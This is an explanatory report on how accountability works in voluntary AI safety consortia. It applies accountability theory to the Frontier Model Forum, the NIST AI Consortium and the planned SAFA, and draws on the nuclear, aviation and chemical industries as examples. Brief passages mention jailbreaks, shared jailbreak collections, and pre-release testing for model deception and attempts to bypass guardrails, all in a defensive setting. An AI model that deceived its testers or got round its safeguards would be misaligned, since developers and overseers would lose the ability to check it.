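# Accountability in voluntary AI safety consortia where no partner holds formal authority

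## What a voluntary AI safety consortium is, and what accountability means inside one

A voluntary AI safety consortium is a standing arrangement in which separate organisations work together to make AI systems safe, while each keeps control of itself. Members can include companies that build AI models, government bodies, universities and outside testers. One example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that its member AI companies fund and oversee. Another is the AI Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. No partner in such a consortium holds formal authority over the others, meaning a legal or contractual right to give binding orders and punish disobedience.

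Suppose that five developers agree to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to share the results before release. Four do so. The fifth, a few weeks behind a rival, releases its model and tests it only afterwards. It has broken no law. The other four can object, but none of them can order the fifth to withdraw the model. Accountability in this group depends on whether the fifth developer has to explain itself, to whom, and what consequences it would face for a bad explanation.

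### Consortium, pledge, contract and regulator

Scholars of organisations would call the five developers a network. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), Provan and Kenis define a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal alongside their own. They exclude joint ventures, in which the partners share ownership, and loose groups of contacts that form by chance. They write that members of a network typically have little formal accountability for its common goals and follow its rules only because they choose to.

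When several companies sign a pledge, they make the same promise, but there may be no meeting at which anyone reports back, no staff to keep records and no procedure for changing the text. A consortium has at least some of these. Its governing protocols are the charter, agreements and procedures by which it admits members, makes decisions, shares information and amends its own rules.

A contract between two parties creates enforceable duties, but only on the points it covers and normally only for those who signed. A developer that lets a government laboratory test its model under such a contract usually owes nothing under it to a rival developer. A regulator has much broader powers. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recall a medical device, require new labelling or withdraw the authorisation to market it,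 all without the manufacturer's agreement.

### Accountability step by step

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, also called the account-holder. People often use the word loosely to mean openness, fairness or good conduct, and Bovens wanted a narrower meaning that an observer could check. He was writing about the European Union, but the definition is general.

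In the example, the actor is the fifth developer and the account-holder might be the other four. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the account-holder specifically, so a blog post for the general public does not qualify. The duty can come from law or custom, or the actor can impose it on itself, as a company does when it volunteers for an audit. The account-holder can ask whether the explanation is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

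Scholars disagree about whether the last step belongs in the definition. Some think that reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens thinks the actor must also face a possible sanction, even if it is never imposed, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at securing redress. Consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they can come from someone other than the account-holder. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

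This allowance matters for a consortium because the four developers may be unable to penalise the fifth themselves. The relation still meets Bovens's test if a large customer or a government acts on their judgement.

Several practices that people present as accountability fall short of it. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which gives an account-holder material to work with but obliges nobody to read the report or answer questions about it. Inviting outside groups to comment on a draft standard is consultation, which comes before a decision, whereas accountability looks back at conduct. Giving orders also differs from accountability, because an order can direct behaviour without requiring anyone to explain anything.

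*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability more strictly than Bovens does, requiring general recognition that the standards are legitimate and that the account-holder has the right to apply them. Under Bovens's definition, the fifth developer is accountable if it feels bound to explain itself and might suffer for a poor explanation. Under Grant and Keohane's, it also matters whether the five have agreed on what counts as a test and whether the fifth accepts four competitors as its judges. A consortium with vague standards could therefore meet Bovens's definition but not Grant and Keohane's.

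Bovens also classifies accountability by direction. It is vertical when the account-holder has formal power over the actor, as a parliament has over a minister, and horizontal when the account-holder has no such power, including between bodies of equal standing. It is diagonal when the account-holder, such as an inspector or auditor, has few powers of compulsion but reports to someone who has more. Accountability in a consortium without formal authority starts out horizontal. If the consortium brings in an evaluator whose findings go to a government with powers to act, some of that accountability becomes diagonal.

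Rost has applied Bovens's conditions to AI governance, rating six arrangements on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". Rost rated the FDA's regime for AI medical devices strong on accountability, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with the developers' consent, adequate. The voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies received a failing rating because the companies decide what to disclose, no forum can require them to justify their safety decisions, and no outside body can impose consequences. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. The effect of weak institutional design also cannot be separated in this sample from the difficulty of judging very capable systems. The failing rating applies to joint pledges and companies' own policies, and does not automatically extend to a consortium, which might supply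 the missing forum.

### Seven mechanisms, and the ones that survive without command

Grant and Keohane studied states, international agencies, charities and multinational firms, all of which operate without a world government above them. That makes their catalogue of seven accountability mechanisms useful for a consortium. Four of the seven rest heavily on delegation, in which one party entrusts power to another and can call it to account for how it uses that power:

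- Hierarchical accountability works inside a single organisation, where a superior can dismiss a subordinate, narrow the job or adjust the pay. It stops at each member's front door. A chief executive can discipline the company's own safety staff and has no such hold over a rival's.
- Supervisory accountability works between organisations, as when states oversee the World Bank through its executive board. The members of a consortium can supervise a shared secretariat in this way, but the secretariat has no matching power over them.
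- Fiscal accountability belongs to whoever provides the money and can demand reports or cut the budget. If members pay for the secretariat, they hold this lever too, and a member that disliked the secretariat's questions could pull it.
- Legal accountability requires a party to justify itself in court against formal rules. Ordinary law still binds every member, and so do the terms of any enforceable agreement. A court can do little with a promise that the parties deliberately kept non-binding.

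The remaining three rest on participation, and they need no chain of command:

- Market accountability is exercised by investors and consumers, who can take their money elsewhere. Grant and Keohane doubt that shareholders will object to conduct that profits the firm at the expense of outsiders. They expect more from the customers of well-known brands.
- Peer accountability arises when organisations evaluate one another. One with a poor rating has trouble persuading the others to cooperate, and so has trouble achieving its own aims.
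- Public reputational accountability covers cases where a bad name is itself the penalty, whether or not any other mechanism is at work.

That leaves mostly market, peer and reputational pressure between members, with the law in the background. In *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, Keohane (2008) later applied the same seven mechanisms to multinational firms. He concluded that firms need institutional links with advocacy groups and other firms to hear demands in time and respond well. A consortium is one way to build such links.

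It is less clear how well the remaining mechanisms work. Grant and Keohane looked at informal networks of government officials, such as securities regulators and central bankers, and judged the constraints in them "quite weak". Participants can demand information from each other and penalise perceived misbehaviour, but they have no public standard to apply. Their cooperation can also turn into collusion against outsiders. Grant and Keohane think diverse membership protects against this, because members with different interests will check one another in a way that members with the same interests may not. Their argument rests on a few examples involving public officials, so it applies to competing AI companies only by analogy. Those companies have a motive to expose each other's misbehaviour, but they also share an interest in rules that cost little to follow.

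Reputational pressure can also punish the wrong party. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of its Brent Spar installation in the North Sea, alleging that 5,000 tons of oil were on board. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the figure. An independent marine certification body eventually broadly confirmed Shell's estimate. Grant and Keohane cite the certifier's finding as a case of peer accountability in which Greenpeace was held to account. The case also suggests that the accuracy of public pressure depends on the measurements behind it, and that someone outside the dispute may have to make them.

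### Three ways to run a network

Which of these pressures a member feels depends partly on how the consortium runs itself. Provan and Kenis describe three forms.

Under shared governance, the members manage everything together, without a separate office. Provan and Kenis expect this to work where trust is widespread among members, members largely agree on goals, and the task requires few specialised skills at the centre. They also expect it to work best with fewer than six to eight members. This is partly because the number of pairs of members grows quickly, from 28 with eight members to 190 with twenty, so beyond a certain size people either neglect the shared work or spend too much time in meetings about it.

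In the lead-organisation form, one member coordinates the others, takes the key decisions and sometimes pays the administrative costs. This form can work with low trust and only modest agreement among members, because each deals mainly with the leader. But power is concentrated in the leader, and the network's goals may end up close to the leader's own.

The third possibility is a separate administrative body that exists only to run the network. It is often a non-profit even when the members are businesses, and it may have a director, staff and a board drawn from the members. Provan and Kenis think it suits the largest networks and those that need the most expertise at the centre, if members agree reasonably well on the network's goals.

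The FMF, with its executive director and its board of member representatives, fits the description of a separate administrative body. NIST's consortium looks more like the lead-organisation form, since NIST selects the participants and contracts with them while pursuing its own measurement research, though one could also class NIST as a government-run administrative body. The form affects who answers to whom. Members answer mainly to the leader in a lead-organisation consortium. When there is a separate administrative body, the members collectively monitor its leadership, but nothing in that arrangement makes one member answer to another.

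Provan and Kenis present their conditions as propositions, based on earlier research and their own observation of networks in fields such as health care. A later literature review, *Modes of network governance revisited*, concluded that researchers had widely adopted the vocabulary but that the theory still needed development and testing. The propositions also concern effectiveness, which Provan and Kenis define as achieving outcomes that members could not normally achieve alone. A consortium could be very effective at sharing research and still impose only light consequences on a member that breaks its commitments.

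### The problem of many hands

Now suppose the fifth developer's model does serious harm. The developer trained the model, and an outside evaluator tested it late. A working group from all five companies, brought together by a government office, wrote the test, which failed to detect the danger. The developer, the evaluator, the working group and the government office can each blame the others.

Thompson (1980) called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. He argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted freely and knowingly.

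Responsibility is harder to assign when the people who contributed to a failure work for different organisations. In April 2010 a drilling rig that BP operated exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that investigations and court cases had still not entirely settled which of the several companies and individuals were responsible. Meanwhile, the US government had held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims. Nobody inside a consortium without formal authority can make one party responsible in that way.

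Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An independent inquiry would first separate individuals' errors from defects in the structure. Specific people would then become overseers, answerable for monitoring the structure and for changing it or recommending changes. He concedes that this involves more people, but each of them has a defined job.

Somebody has to appoint the overseers and protect them. A government can do that by law, but a consortium needs its members' consent, including that of members the overseers may later criticise. Thompson's account of the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how strong the pressure to avoid blaming individuals can be. The commissioners declined to do so, and one of the co-chairs later explained that it would have torn the commission apart. Thompson thinks this weakened their proposals, because readers could not tell which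 roles needed redesigning. A consortium's leaders have an even stronger reason to avoid naming anyone, because members can leave.

Bovens also describes a problem of many eyes, in which one actor may owe explanations to several account-holders who apply different criteria. A developer might satisfy its fellow members on shared research but not a government on national security or customers on reliability. Adding account-holders does not necessarily increase accountability, and Bovens warns that an accumulation of them can become dysfunctional.

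### Four arrangements side by side

Two newer arrangements should be considered alongside the FMF and the NIST AI Consortium. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary pledge rather than a consortium. In the same month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a self-regulatory body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

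| Arrangement | Who convenes it | Who pays | What is signed | Who can remove a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF | Member AI companies, through a board of their representatives | Member companies, through fees | Unknown | Unknown |
| NIST AI Consortium | NIST, which screens applicants | Unknown | A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST, or in some cases another agreement | Unknown |
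| White House Accord (a pledge) | The White House | Unknown | A voluntary document on internal controls and outside auditing | Unknown |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A rule may exist even where an entry is unknown. The last column matters most for peer accountability, because expulsion is probably the heaviest penalty members can impose on one another without outside help. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains how the agency screens organisations before they join but gives no procedure for expelling one. The agency does promise "appropriate action" against members whose public statements about the consortium go beyond an approved text.

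### The main views and where they part

The main views differ first over who should hold members to account. One is that members can hold each other to account, since they understand the technology and each has something to lose if the others stop cooperating. Another gives the central role to government, which can bring competitors together and question them without commanding them. A third is that developers should answer to independent evaluators, because neither competitors nor officials can judge a model well without someone who has tested it. Critics of all three views object to the voluntary consortium itself. Some want binding law instead, and others fear that a club of leading companies will behave like a cartel.

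They also want accountability for different reasons. Bovens distinguishes three purposes it serves in public life, which are to give citizens democratic control, prevent the abuse of power, and help organisations learn. An arrangement can serve one purpose well and another badly. For example, a private forum where engineers speak frankly about failures may teach its members a great deal while giving voters no control.

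The disagreement becomes practical on five points:

- Evaluation criteria: who sets the tests, measures and thresholds, and can a member actually fail them?
- Review of the governing protocols: who checks the consortium's own rules and the way members act under them?
- Resource cost: who bears the money, staff time, computing, legal work, delay and risk of disclosure that taking part demands?
- Public reporting: what do outsiders learn, and can they verify it?
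- What follows a failure: when a member falls short, who responds, and with what?

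## The case that members can hold one another to account

People who trust members to police each other argue that developers have both the knowledge and the motive to do it. Engineers who build frontier AI models know more about them than outsiders do, including which safety tests are easy to pass and which statements in a rival's safety report look poorly supported. A serious accident at one developer would also harm the others. If one company's model helped somebody carry out a major attack, customers, legislators and courts would probably react against other developers too.

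Supporters add that companies speak more freely to peers than to officials. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives part of the reasoning in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which says that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The FMF treats incident reporting, meaning a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, as a separate tool that the law may require, and it does not conclude that governments should stay out. It worries that companies will share less if joining a sharing forum also triggers a duty to report.

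### From a shared interest to pressure on one member

A shared interest in safety does not by itself make any one company careful. Suppose a serious accident at any one of six developers would bring restrictions that cost each of them 10, and one developer could prevent such an accident at its own company by spending 15 on further tests. The tests would save the group 60 but save that developer only 10, so it skips them. A penalty of more than 5 for skipping them would change its decision.

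Someone still has to detect the shortcut and press a complaint. If doing so would cost a rival 12, that rival does better to accept the loss of 10 and hope another company acts. If the five rivals split the cost, each pays 2.4 to avoid the loss of 10.

On this reasoning, a consortium needs a shared budget for monitoring members and a consequence large enough to outweigh what a member saves by being careless, but the consequence need not be harsh. The example leaves out two complications. The developer at fault would probably lose more than the rest, which gives it a further reason to take care, but its rivals might win the customers it lost, which weakens their reason to prevent the accident.

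Consortium members can monitor some of one another's work with little effort. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and in August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Unreleased models, training methods and internal incidents are harder for a rival to see, so the consortium has to provide access to them.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

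The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is the longest-running attempt by the leading developers to work on safety together. It is legally a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, although it says it does not lobby. Its mandates are to identify good practice, advance the science of frontier safety and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies that might need watching supply both its board and its money.

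The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists what a company must do to join:

- It must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For this purpose a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities.
- It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
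- It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- It must commit to taking part in the FMF's workshops and activities, and to supporting its safety work financially for at least three years.

Most of the safety tests require a company to have a process, but not to show its results. A company can qualify by showing that a review could stop a release, even if no review ever has. The criteria also set no schedule for re-examining members.

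Members took on a further arrangement in March 2025, when all of them signed an agreement on sharing information. The FMF had spent the previous year defining its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and the deliberate poisoning of its data.
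- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on what it knows about likely attackers, their methods or the technical signs of an intrusion.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

If one member finds a jailbreak that defeats its own safeguards and might defeat everyone else's, it may share the technique with the other five in confidence. They may then test it on their own models, repair their defences or plan how to respond to an attack. The agreement limits recipients to nine kinds of use, all related to safety and security, and none of them is judging the company that supplied the information. Members can therefore learn a good deal from one another's failures, but the terms seem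 to give them little scope to use those failures as evidence against anyone.

A member must pay its fees, take part, publish its guidelines and respect the limits on what it receives. It may share findings, but neither the membership criteria nor the FMF's accounts of the agreement require it to share any particular one, delay a risky release, let another company inspect its work or answer other members' questions. They also state no penalty for a company that takes information and gives none, and no procedure for expelling it. Measured against Bovens's definition, the arrangement gives members a place to explain themselves but no clear duty to do so.

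The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reports that members use the channel. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things they had shared. The FMF had also used shared material to develop guidance and test data for requests in biology and computer security that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. By May, it was crediting the channel with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

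Those are the organisation's own judgements of its work. Neither account gives the number of items shared or shows whether one company supplied most of them, so an outsider cannot tell whether members contribute equally. Even frequent sharing would be evidence of cooperation, which is easier to achieve than criticism. Nothing in these accounts would reveal whether five members had pressed the sixth to postpone a release, successfully or not.

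The FMF plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring what it could share with governments. Its executive director testified that he joined because industry would need trusted channels for telling the public and policymakers about capabilities and risks (Meserole, 2026). The FMF has already given members one tool for judging each other's failures, a preliminary scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is.

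### The plan for a stronger body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more demanding proposal in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers.

FINRA is a private non-profit that its members fund. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, and FINRA can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the industry. These brokers can't avoid its rulings by resigning and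 continuing to trade. This form of self-regulation therefore relies on formal authority that the state grants and supervises.

Hassabis's body would begin with much less. It would choose a set of benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed their thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". Those developers would voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and national laboratories, the body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass guardrails.

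The developers would help write the tests at first. Hassabis wants the body to build enough expertise of its own to set tests that the companies have not seen, so that they cannot tune their models to pass. He expects industry to provide most of the money, since large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing, and he wants independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. If the assessments proved reliable, the government could require frontier models to pass them before release in the US market. The body might even coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

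Hassabis starts with voluntary cooperation, but he treats it as a trial period for a rule that companies would later have to obey.

Competitors who quickly supported the idea included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to go further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he favoured a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block releases from its first day. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

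The federal part of the plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

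The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to set up SAFA without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

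SAFA would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 李 adds that it would spell out how companies should carry out voluntary safety promises they had already made. Spelling out these promises could matter a great deal for accountability, because members can more easily catch one another breaking a precise promise than a vague one.

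| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who takes part | Most brokers, by law | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Undecided |
| Testing or inspection | Monitors markets and members | Tests models before release | Sets standards; whether it runs its own tests is undecided |
| Consequence of failing | Fine, suspension or a ban | Eventually, no release in the US market | Not set out |

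The working group had also not settled how SAFA would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the testing that frontier models will need. The first round of assessments was not expected to cover Meta, a member of the FMF, or many open-source developers, though their models might come under the standards later if they became capable enough. One person who had worked with the FMF was sceptical of the plan, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public worry.

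These details rest largely on anonymous sources. No launch had been reported by early December 2026, so SAFA should still count as a plan. Whether it would strengthen peer accountability depends mostly on what happens to a developer that fails a SAFA standard (the last row of the table). The developer might lose a certificate that customers or insurers demand, or it might only receive a letter expressing disappointment.

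### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both. They argue that AI consortia could likewise draw on the expertise and resources of the leading developers. Five of their seven recommendations are for consortia and two are for national regulators.

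Nuclear power is the most favourable case for the view that members can hold one another to account. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that operated US reactors feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees described their predicament in the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

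Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An INPO team visits each plant about every two years, usually for around two weeks. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other operators, so they know the work and will return to plants that face the same inspections. The team watches the staff at work, interviews them and compares what it finds with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

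INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant has to sit among people who know its rating and whose own companies depend on it improving. Rees thought this pressure was central to INPO's influence. It reaches the person who can change budgets and replace managers, while a technical report to the plant's engineers may not reach that person.

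The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. A poor rating can therefore raise a company's premiums, which adds financial pressure even though INPO has no power to issue fines.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reinforces INPO's peer pressure. It licenses the plants, keeps its own inspectors at them and can shut them down. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's criticism removed the company's leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's management during the 1980s without getting adequate improvement. In 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the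 company's chairman and president soon left.

US nuclear plants became much more reliable in the decades after Three Mile Island. The NRC was also tightening its rules in those years, so nobody can credit the whole improvement to INPO.

### Aviation: shared data without named culprits

US airlines use a gentler method, pooling their safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry started in 2007. An airline downloads the records from its aircraft and looks for warning signs, such as approaching the runway too fast or too steeply. Pilots and other staff also report their own mistakes, under schemes that usually protect them from punishment if the mistake was unintentional.

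The airlines pass this safety data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which removes identifying details and combines the data across airlines. FAA and industry representatives jointly decide what analysts may study. An airline can compare its own rate of unsafe approaches with the group's, but it cannot look up a named competitor's. An FAA rule also stops the agency from using data from approved flight-monitoring programmes to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

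Another joint body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, turns findings about risk into safety measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. Government and industry created it in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80 per cent in ten years, and it reported a fall of 83 per cent. ASIAS can have contributed little to that fall, since it began near the end of the period. Airlines had also been installing better warning equipment.

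The FMF's agreement looks much more like this pool of data than an INPO inspection. The agreement and the pool both encourage candour by limiting what recipients may do with a disclosure. But an airline that is told its unsafe-approach rate is above average does not have to explain itself to anybody, so the pool serves what Bovens calls learning better than it serves control. If an airline behaves recklessly, the FAA can suspend its certificate, so the airlines do not have to rely on one another to stop it. Anonymity is also harder to arrange among six developers than among dozens of airlines, because a description of a flaw may reveal whose model it came from.

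### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to nearby communities. Companies assessed their own progress without outside audits, and the association did not expel companies for failing to comply.

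Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their releases of listed chemicals, and weighted the releases by toxicity. They compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

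King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Heavy polluters could benefit from the reputation of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme without doing the work meant to earn it. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot rule out other differences between members and non-members. Still, the result weakens the case that a shared reputation is enough to hold members to account, since the Bhopal disaster had already given chemical companies a reason to protect theirs.

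Pollution may also be a harsh test of Responsible Care, a programme inspired by a fatal accident. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of the programme in 2013, covering plants from 1988 to 2001. One found that members' plants released more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but the other found that membership reduced accidents. A company loses a great deal from an explosion at its own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbours. If the same pattern holds in AI, peer programmes should work better against failures that hurt the developer than against harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

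In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, and it published more data on their performance. A company could no longer vouch for itself, and an auditor could withhold a certificate. The certificate covers how a company manages its risks, though, and sets no limit on its pollution. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the certified programme did better.

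### What AI developers share with these industries

Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few and understand one another's technology, and the public may well blame all of them for what one does. The FMF has six members, which is also within the range where Provan and Kenis expect organisations to be able to govern a network together. Its admission tests give some protection against the problem King and Lenox found, in which poor performers join to benefit from the group's reputation.

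However, those same tests exclude careless developers, which leaves their peers with less influence over them. INPO covers every US reactor, but the FMF's members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. An accident at one of those companies could damage the members as badly as an accident at one of their own.

AI developers also compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did. When INPO began, most US electricity companies were regulated monopolies in their own territories, so an operator lost little by teaching another how to run a plant safely. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, and a company that delays a release by a few weeks can lose a contract. The FMF tries to manage this by keeping the categories of shared information narrow and protecting intellectual property. Antitrust law also limits how far rivals may coordinate.

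A third difference is that reactor operators could agree fairly well on what good performance looked like. They could compare plants by their unplanned shutdowns and their workers' radiation doses. AI developers have no equally settled measure of whether a model is safe, so a company can more easily dispute a bad rating from a competitor.

Even a good measure would need consequences for poor results. The FMF's published rules don't provide for peer inspections, ratings shown to chief executives or a link to insurance premiums. No US federal agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. Law alone would not be enough, because US chemical companies already had an environmental regulator when Responsible Care disappointed. INPO seems to have worked better because its members learned which plants were bad and people with power over those plants acted on that information.

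Developers have sometimes held back on their own. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported on 30 November that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models. Each company made those decisions for itself, so they are evidence of restraint, not peer pressure. Neither leader presented them as a reason against stricter rules.

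Amodei, whose company is one of the three behind SAFA, went further that day. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, he suggested that the government have authority to block training runs or releases, and wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He was asking for the state backing that the reported plan had dropped. A supporter of peer accountability can still reply that no voluntary group should have to achieve universal compliance, and that companies can correct one another while Congress debates.

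## The case for government as convener without command

People who favour this arrangement think a government can do a lot by bringing AI developers together, even if it has no power to give them orders. In their view, rivals often fail to cooperate because nobody does the practical work of choosing who attends meetings, recording what each company promised and asking about it three months later. A public body can do that work without a new law. It also answers to voters, whereas an industry body answers mainly to the companies that fund it.

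One of the five developers that agreed to test whether their models could help with biological weapons might have delayed its release if it had been sure its rivals would do the same. A government office could ask all five to promise their results by the same date and record those promises. It could also lend them scientists who know which answers would actually help an attacker. If a developer missed the deadline, an official could call the next morning to ask where its results were.

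The developer could still refuse, but it would be refusing a government it will deal with again when it wants a contract or an export licence, or when Congress drafts a bill. Political scientists call the effect of possible legislation the "shadow of hierarchy". Companies take a voluntary promise more seriously when they expect that breaking it will lead to a law.

### What a government can bring

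Governments can bring together companies that do not all belong to the same industry body. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a White House meeting on 4 August 2026 at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies tried to end the confusion over how the US would regulate frontier models. Eight weeks later xAI signed the White House Accord, although it does not belong to the FMF. But the six signatories did not include Amazon or Microsoft, both FMF members. Smaller developers also disliked the government's decision to keep its rulebook private, so a convener may need to consider the companies it leaves out.

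Governments also have knowledge that companies cannot buy. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A tester may need secret information, for example, to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerously accurate. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and in 2025 the two announced a tool for spotting dangerous nuclear questions. OpenAI was arguing for a federal scheme that would suit it, but governments have this secret knowledge whatever the company's motives.

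### Joining the NIST AI Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium is the largest standing example of this approach. To join, an organisation sends NIST a letter of interest describing its intended role, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical resources it would use. The letter should contain no trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in it as proprietary. NIST screens the applicants, selects from those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and expects to review new letters about twice a year. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals cannot.

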